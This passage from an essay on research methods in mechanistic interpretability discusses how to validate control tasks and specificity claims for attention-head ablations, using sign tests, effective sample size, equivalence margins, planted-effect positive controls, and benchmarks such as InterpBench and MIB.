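The reverse disagreement can occur if she deliberately wrote demanding controls, such as word-by-word translation, while the outside tasks were much less similar to copying. If the outside tasks barely respond to the same unrelated ablation, passing them is not evidence of specificity, and the claim is not established. If they do respond, the heads are probably somewhat specific, but they serve translation as well as copying. A researcher has little incentive to write controls that count against her claim, so a failure on her own controls needs an explanation even when the independent group passes, which is one reason to keep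 her controls in the evaluation.

### How much a few controls can show

Dividing the controls leaves fewer in each group. The simplest way to see what this costs is a sign test, which ignores the size of the gaps and counts how many controls dropped less than the target. If the claim is false and each control is equally likely to drop more or less than the target, the probability that all four drop less is

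$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.06.$$

With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Four controls can't reach the usual 5% threshold on this test, even if they all point in the right direction.

In the worked example, three of the four independent controls dropped less than the target, which gives a one-sided sign-test p-value of 5/16, or about 0.31. Across all eight controls, seven dropped less, which gives 9/256, or about 0.035. Pooling would therefore produce a significant result that neither group could produce alone, and that result would come mostly from the researcher's own controls. Finding more independent controls is a better way to gain statistical power. Even then, a significant sign test would show only that the gap tends to be above zero, not that it reaches 10.

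Guha Neogi and colleagues faced this limit in another experiment, where they compared search methods in four scenarios. The smallest two-sided p-value their test could give was 0.125, so they reported each scenario's result and did not claim significance.

The sign test also assumes that the controls are statistically independent. Controls made from one template tend to rise and fall together, so each additional one adds less information. If $n$ controls have an average correlation of $r$, they count as

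$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Eight controls from one template with a correlation of 0.6 count as 8/5.2, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same ceiling for repeated ratings by one model. Ten ratings of an answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on its main benchmark.

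Correlations this high do occur in benchmarks. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics questions from the same template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 questions was 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten questions came from each of ten templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per rule, questions from the same rule had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91. The benchmark was only as informative as about 130 independent questions, and allowing for this widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

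A shared source doesn't always have such a large effect. Qiu also analysed programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and the correlation within a repository was typically below 0.04. Nor do different makers guarantee statistical independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, whose errors are so similar that they count as about two independent judges. Four outside teams who all write multiple-choice questions could produce controls with the same weakness, so the labels and the correlation address different problems.

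The researcher usually can't estimate $r$ from the controls she is trying to evaluate. If they all come from one template, she can't see how much templates differ, and the controls' close agreement makes the result look precise. Her controls in the example dropped by 4 to 6 points, as we might expect from four near-copies. Qiu demonstrated the problem by calculating 95% confidence intervals for the programming benchmark from the selected tasks alone, resampling whole repositories. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one.

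Qiu solved most of this problem using results from other systems. From ten earlier submissions to the benchmark, Qiu predicted how much the spread of a typical new score would increase if the tasks were concentrated in fewer repositories. The predictions were within 3% as long as there were at least two repositories. A researcher could similarly run many unrelated ablations on several control tasks from each of several templates, and measure how closely the drops within a template agree. This assumes that the drops are about as correlated when she ablates the claimed heads.

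### Three verdicts instead of two

With a pass mark, an evaluator must choose between two verdicts even if the data can't support either. The four independent gaps in the worked example are 6, 2, 10 and −2 points. If these controls are a random sample of possible tasks, the 90% confidence interval for the average gap runs from −2.1 to 10.1. The estimate of 4 is below the pass mark, so the claim does not stand, but a true gap of 10 is just inside the interval. With eight independent controls that had the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 7.5, which would clearly exclude a gap of 10.

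A stricter version of the procedure would therefore use the whole interval. The heads would count as specific if the interval lies above the mark and as not specific enough if it lies below. If the interval includes the mark, the result would be inconclusive. We would accept the claim only if the heads count as specific.

Researchers often mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of no difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant p-value can mean either that two things are equivalent or that the study was too small. To claim equivalence, a researcher has to declare in advance the largest difference that would still count as equivalent, preferably based on something like a known noise level. For a specificity gap, she could base it on how much the gap varies when she ablates unrelated heads. Declaring a margin seems to be rare in research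 on model compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources claiming that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand.

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used three verdicts for the controls in an evaluation of AI agents. They trained a model to ask for information that a task requires but the user never mentioned, and scored it by the share of the required evidence it found. They wrote seven of their eight controls into the code in advance, with margins and a stated consequence if a control matched the trained model. A control counts as "separated" if the confidence interval for the trained model's lead over it is entirely above zero, "equivalent" if the interval includes zero and stays within the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

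One control tested whether the agent needs separate models to ask questions and draft the answer, by letting the trained model do both. When each version could ask up to eight questions and stop early, the difference was −0.3 points (interval −1.3 to 0.8). The interval fell within the 5-point margin, so the verdict was "equivalent". When Levy and colleagues compared the versions after the same number of questions, the two-model version led by 2.2 points (interval 1.1 to 3.4), and the verdict was "separated".

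Under other definitions of the three verdicts, both results would have counted as equivalent. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) checks for equivalence first, so any interval inside the margin counts as equivalent even if it excludes zero. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats two systems as separable only if the difference is both significant and larger than the margin. A researcher who chose among these rules after seeing an interval from 1.1 to 3.4 could report whichever verdict she preferred. Excluding zero is too weak a requirement for a specificity claim, because a gap between 0.5 and 7.5 points would meet it despite being well short of 10.

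Levy and colleagues also name three uninformative controls. Two include no questions and so produce no evidence, which means the trained model beats them by about 88 points regardless of how good its questions are. The third repeats the questions from a recorded run to check that the system gives the same result, so its difference from that run is always zero. An off-target task on which the intact model can only guess is also uninformative, so the researcher should exclude such tasks from both groups before she ablates anything. If this leaves no independent controls, the verdict is inconclusive, however well her own controls turn out.

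The same team made all eight controls in that study, so it has no split by origin. The rules set in advance applied to a comparison with an untrained version of the questioner, so Levy and colleagues describe the results for the trained version as exploratory. Their study is a precedent for the verdicts and for naming useless controls, and *NoeVera* is a precedent for splitting controls by origin.

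Huang's result for GPT-2 would count as inconclusive. The selected heads' specificity gap between copying and arithmetic was 0.139 nats, within the middle 90% of gaps for random sets of heads (−0.130 to 0.163). Huang tried no other off-target tasks, so there are no groups of controls to compare. Five or more tasks from unrelated sources, on which GPT-2 does about as well as on copying, would test the claim much better than a third run with the same sums.

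## How a control is itself validated

A control can be useless even if outsiders made it and the researcher fixed it in advance. The researcher needs evidence that it detects an effect when there is one and gives a null result when there is none. The control should also match the target condition in everything except the factor under test. A baseline record helps, but it can't show how large an effect the test would miss.

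### Planting a known effect

A positive control can show this if the researcher chooses the size of the effect:

1. Choose the smallest effect that would change the verdict, such as a 5-point drop on an off-target task.
2. Create an effect of that size.
3. Run the test many times with the same settings and number of examples as in the real experiment, and count how often it finds the effect.
4. Repeat this without the planted effect and count the false alarms.

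When a researcher plants a known effect to validate a control, where she plants it determines which parts of the procedure she tests. Changing 5% of the answers in the results file from right to wrong tests only the statistics. Ablating attention heads already known to serve the off-target task also tests the ablation code and the scoring, so only this check could have caught an error like the one Huang found in existing ablation code.

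Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, describe a probe that failed such a check. They studied a small AI system with a module that repeats a computation and controls when to stop. They tested whether the full history of the module's signals predicts a correct answer better than the last signal alone. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, and decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 0.03 would matter.

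The first result was null, but tests with planted artificial signals showed that the probe was biased towards finding nothing. The bias came from overfitting. A probe that reads the whole history has more inputs than one that reads only the last signal, so it probably learned more accidental patterns that didn't hold in new data. If the history raised the probe's score by 0.03 and overfitting lowered it by 0.03, the measured gain would be zero.

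After they recalibrated the probe, it detected planted signals of about the size that mattered. On the real data, from twelve trained copies of the system, the gain was still only 0.0007 (interval −0.0065 to 0.0079). The recalibration made a gain easier to find, so it can't easily explain why they found none. They then made it a rule to report a null result only if the test could detect a planted effect of the relevant size. In a later experiment, a probe met its preregistered condition but its positive control failed, so they made no claim.

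A positive control supports a test only for the kind of effect the researcher planted. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested whether the activations of selected attention heads can carry an operation from one prompt to another, for example by making a model add when the prompt tells it to subtract. None of the heads tested did this cleanly.

Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transfer by using a function vector, which is an average of activations over examples of a task. Earlier research had shown that function vectors can make a model perform the task. Adding one to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the rate stayed at 0.00. In the real test, the heads had to override explicit instructions, so the check succeeded only under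 easier conditions.

Quirke then trained three copies of a small transformer to add and subtract. In one copy, a compact internal state selected the operation, and the method could use it to override the instruction. This raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest random vector reached 0.33. The other two copies formed no such state, so they could not serve as positive controls. Even the successful test used a state in the residual stream, not in an attention head. Quirke therefore concludes only that the tested heads did not transfer an operation, and leaves open whether the models contain a state that could.

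### How an equivalence margin works

Detecting a planted effect shows that a test is sensitive, but not that the real effect is small. To claim that ablating the heads leaves an off-target task practically unharmed, the researcher needs an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. If $\Delta$ is the true difference, an ordinary test starts from the assumption that $\Delta = 0$. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption,

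$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta,$$

and she can claim equivalence only if the data rule it out. The usual way is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

The number of questions matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that ablating the heads changes whether the model is right on a share $c$ of $n$ questions, with equally many changes in each direction. The measured difference is exactly zero, and the interval extends on either side by about

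$$1.645\sqrt{c/n}.$$

With $c = 10\%$, this is 3.7 percentage points for 200 questions and 1.6 for 1,000, so the researcher can claim equivalence within a margin of 3 points only with the larger set. An ordinary significance test would have shown "no significant difference" with either set.

Four results from Arrabal-Campos and colleagues show the possible outcomes.

| Comparison | Estimate and interval | Smallest effect that matters | Conclusion |
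|---|---|---|---|
| Full history of signals against the last signal | 0.0007 (−0.0065 to 0.0079) | 0.03 | Any gain is too small to matter |
| Best possible gain from allocating a language model's repeated answers by the stakes | 0.0236 (0.0150 to 0.0326) | 0.04 | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| Share of the possible benefit captured by planning ahead, in two kinds of task | −0.004 (−0.150 to 0.241) | None declared | Inconclusive |
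| Repeat of an experiment that had found an accuracy loss of 0.055 | −0.011 (−0.068 to 0.045) | None declared | Compatible with both no loss and the original loss |

Quirke applied the same reasoning to a success rate. In one experiment, all 32 attempts to switch an operation failed. The upper confidence limit on the success rate was 10.9%, below the 30% that Quirke had specified beforehand as the effect to look for. The result rules out an effect that large but not a success rate of 5%, which a researcher might also care about.

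A wide equivalence margin makes it easy to claim that the off-target task was unharmed. If a specificity claim needs a 10-point gap between the target and off-target tasks, a 10-point margin would allow off-target damage as large as that gap.

### Checking for a known zero and for hidden differences

The opposite check is to run the test where the right answer is zero. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues required this in a pilot study, and three designs in a row failed to reproduce a known zero. They rejected each design before drawing any conclusions from it. The third failure also revealed something about the supposed zero, which led them to redesign the main experiment. A failed check can therefore mean that the researcher was wrong about what the control should show.

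The study's largest apparent finding came from a badly matched control. The system scored 0.921 when it chose how many steps to spend on each problem, compared with 0.698 for the best method that assigned the number of steps in advance. This looked like strong evidence that observing its own progress helps the system decide when to stop, but the self-stopping version also produced its answer differently. It used a weighted mixture of its states at all steps, while the others used only the final state. The part of the system that produces the answer had been trained only on mixtures.

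Self-stopping had an advantage of 0.430 over giving every problem the same number of steps. A reviewer asked for another control, which forced the system to use the numbers of steps it had chosen for itself. This recovered only 0.047 of the advantage. Recalculating the answers from recorded states showed that the remaining 0.383 came from the use of mixtures.

They then used mixtures in both conditions and gave each problem the stopping pattern of a different problem. This lowered the score by only 0.0011. They also checked that the swapped patterns differed from the originals. The swap changed the number of steps by 1.44 on average, more than the standard deviation between problems (1.26).

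### Models with a known mechanism

For a test of circuits, the most direct positive control is a model with a known circuit. A tool called Tracr can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer. However, most of the weights in these models are zero, which makes them very different from trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, instead used training to install known circuits in more realistic models:

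1. Take a model with a known circuit as the reference, and assign each part of that circuit to a part of a new transformer.
2. Run both models on one input, but give one part of the reference and the matching part of the transformer the values they have on another input. Train the transformer to produce the same output as the reference.
3. Do the same with a part of the transformer that lies outside the circuit, and penalize any departure from the right answer.
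4. Train the transformer on ordinary inputs as well, so that it performs the task without any intervention.

Step 3 was their main addition to an earlier method. Without it, a transformer could match the reference in step 2 and still use parts outside the intended circuit. They used this step to train each of the main models until it passed both kinds of intervention on every validation example. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement small programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

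Researchers can use these models to check for both kinds of error. Ablating parts of the true circuit should cause damage, and ablating parts outside it should not. Researchers can also measure how well a discovery method finds the circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, with subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison based mostly on circuits found by hand had shown no significant difference.

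However, the installed circuit may not be the whole mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros instead, parts outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Training only teaches the model to ignore the outside parts on inputs from the task, so those parts may still matter on other inputs.

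Success on InterpBench models may not carry over to ordinary language models, which are much larger and perform many tasks with overlapping parts. Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so it can't be used to validate off-target control tasks, which require a second ability to test. Specificity claims depend most on this kind of control. Gupta and colleagues propose models with several circuits as future work.

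The researchers also describe the benchmark as a worst case, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will fail on the largest ones. This claim may be too strong. The models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained so thoroughly, and this may have handicapped methods that rely on gradients.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later trained a model with a known IOI circuit and scored methods by the probability of ranking a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Patching every connection individually scored 0.28, worse than random rankings (0.44), while the best method scored 0.81. But on the IOI task in ordinary GPT-2, individual patching produced the circuits that best matched the full model's behaviour. The two tests used different measures, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. Still, someone who relied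 only on the known-circuit model would have rejected a method that worked very well on GPT-2.

### What a shared benchmark standardizes

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, supplied several of the tasks in Li and Subramani's study of circuits. It fixes much of what a researcher could otherwise adjust in favour of her method: the tasks, the altered version of each question, the scores, and the split of the data into training, validation and test sets. Users can try their methods on a public test set, but the official results come from a private one. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

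The main score for circuits starts from faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit $C$ reproduces:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. One of the benchmark's two circuit scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Averaging over sizes prevents anyone from improving the score by reporting only the most favorable size. Random circuits, averaged over three draws, score between 0.68 and 0.75. One of the best methods scores between 0.00 and 0.22, so the score distinguishes good methods from random choice.

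MIB also publishes the accuracy of four intact models on every task. GPT-2 gets 92% on IOI but 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition, and Mueller and colleagues test its circuits only on IOI. Other researchers can't always reuse these figures. Gemma 2 2B scored 82% on IOI in MIB but 100% in Li and Subramani's study. The difference may come from the model version, the prompts or the scoring.

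Researchers still choose the discovery method and submit the circuits. In a second part of the benchmark, which tests whether particular activations represent a concept, they also choose where in the model to look and how to divide the activations into features. Most importantly, the circuit scores compare methods and don't test whether a circuit is specific to its task. Each circuit is scored only on the task it was found for, so attention heads that matter for every task could score well. Researchers who claim specificity have to add their own off-target controls.

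### Published criteria and what they require of a control

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three criteria for a circuit. It should perform as well as the whole model (preservation), removing it should remove the model's ability to do the task (localization), and it should contain no unnecessary connections (minimality). They tested two circuits built with Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in transformers.

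Both built-in circuits met all three criteria, which shows that a true circuit can pass the tests. Of the discovered circuits, an induction circuit met localization and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation met only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years met none.

The strict tests of preservation and localization assume that the circuit is good and look for evidence against it. For preservation, the starting assumption is

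$$\left|P(\text{circuit outperforms model}) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1.$$

This reverses the logic of an equivalence test, because too little data makes a circuit more likely to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit outperforms the model on 70% of examples, when the permitted limit is 60%. The circuit passes with 14 wins in 20 examples, where the p-value against that limit is about 0.25, but fails with 140 wins in 200, where it is about 0.002. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real failure. One could measure this by removing a necessary connection from a built-in circuit and counting how often the tests reject the damaged circuit.

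Their other tests depend on random controls. They compare the candidate circuit with random circuits made of real paths from the model's input to its output. Larger random circuits are harder to beat, partly because they are more likely to contain the candidate circuit. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit, assume the path is irrelevant, and measure the effect of removing one of the path's connections. In the Python circuit, removing the added connections had almost no effect, so even a connection with a tiny effect could seem necessary by comparison. The circuit passed although they could remove some of its connections without harm.

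Quirke requires different controls for a claim that a head carries an operation between prompts:

- **Same computation.** The activations come from a prompt that asks for the same operation as the target prompt but differs in wording or other surface features. If they change the answer scores as much as activations from a different operation, the effect isn't specific to the operation.
- **Same answer.** The two prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer, such as 5 + 2 and 9 − 2. A similar effect here suggests that the activations carry the answer.
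- **Same prompt.** The researcher writes a prompt's own activations back into it. The output should not change.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a same-computation control gave evidence against the claim that one attention head selects the operation in clock-time problems. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, while the largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's original activations while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Moving that head's activations from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt also raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, as expected if the head selects the operation. But the same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats, so the head seems to carry general context instead.

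The same-prompt control can reveal a patch that accidentally disturbs the model, but not one that does nothing because of a coding error, since a correct patch would also leave the output unchanged. The researcher needs a positive control to catch that error.

The website Mechanistic Validity lists criteria for interpretability claims. One of them, *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, concerns the intervention and not the choice of control tasks. It requires evidence that the damage from an ablation comes from losing the ablated part's own computation, not from disturbing other parts. The researcher should compare the results of replacing the part's activations with their average, with zero and with activations from another input. Using only one of these methods earns a partial pass.

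Relying on a single ablation method can mislead. For the IOI and year-comparison circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model seemed to do less damage than removing the circuit when they replaced activations with those from an altered input, but not when they replaced them with zeros. In InterpBench, it was zeros that produced unexpected effects. Comparing methods is reassuring when the results agree, but it doesn't show which method is right when they differ.

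| Criteria | Control | What the control has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Random circuits | Consist of real paths, with a size that makes the comparison demanding enough |
| Shi and colleagues | Random path added to the circuit | Be irrelevant to the task, which they assume |
| Quirke | Activations from other prompts | Share the operation or the answer with the target prompt |
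| Quirke | The prompt's own activations | Leave the output unchanged |
| Mechanistic Validity | Other forms of ablation | Cause a similar amount of damage |

None of these criteria asks who made the control or when.

### Proposals for disclosure and auditing

Two position papers from 2026 propose ways to make authors' assumptions easier to check. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes rules for papers that make causal claims about a model's parts. The abstract should state whether the claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section and give a way to test each important one, or at least state what would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The rules don't mention control tasks, but a paper following them would state assumptions like "translation does not depend on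 the copying heads."

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one person examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. The second covered 30 papers and again found none, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a particular section, so this result was almost certain. A simple positive control would have been to include a paper known to have such a section. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging how far the authors disclosed their assumptions. The first audit is better evidence, although Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately and don't claim that the sample is representative.

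In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose continuing review after publication on a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn common lessons into guidelines. They also suggest software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone later found a fault in a control task, researchers could use this record to find every claim that relied on it.

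One draft guideline from Lan and colleagues is to run a method on null baselines, such as random models or scrambled labels, and check that the results get worse. This is useful, but the assumption behind random labels has already failed once, so the guideline would also need to include the expected result and the reason for expecting it. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to remain open to revision and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

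Neither paper reports that any venue has adopted its proposal. Lin and Liu recommend that the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML add their rules to existing submission checklists. Lan and colleagues write that they have not yet recruited users for the platform. Quirke, a co-author, lists their paper as accepted to ICML 2026, but publishing a proposal does not commit the conference to following it.
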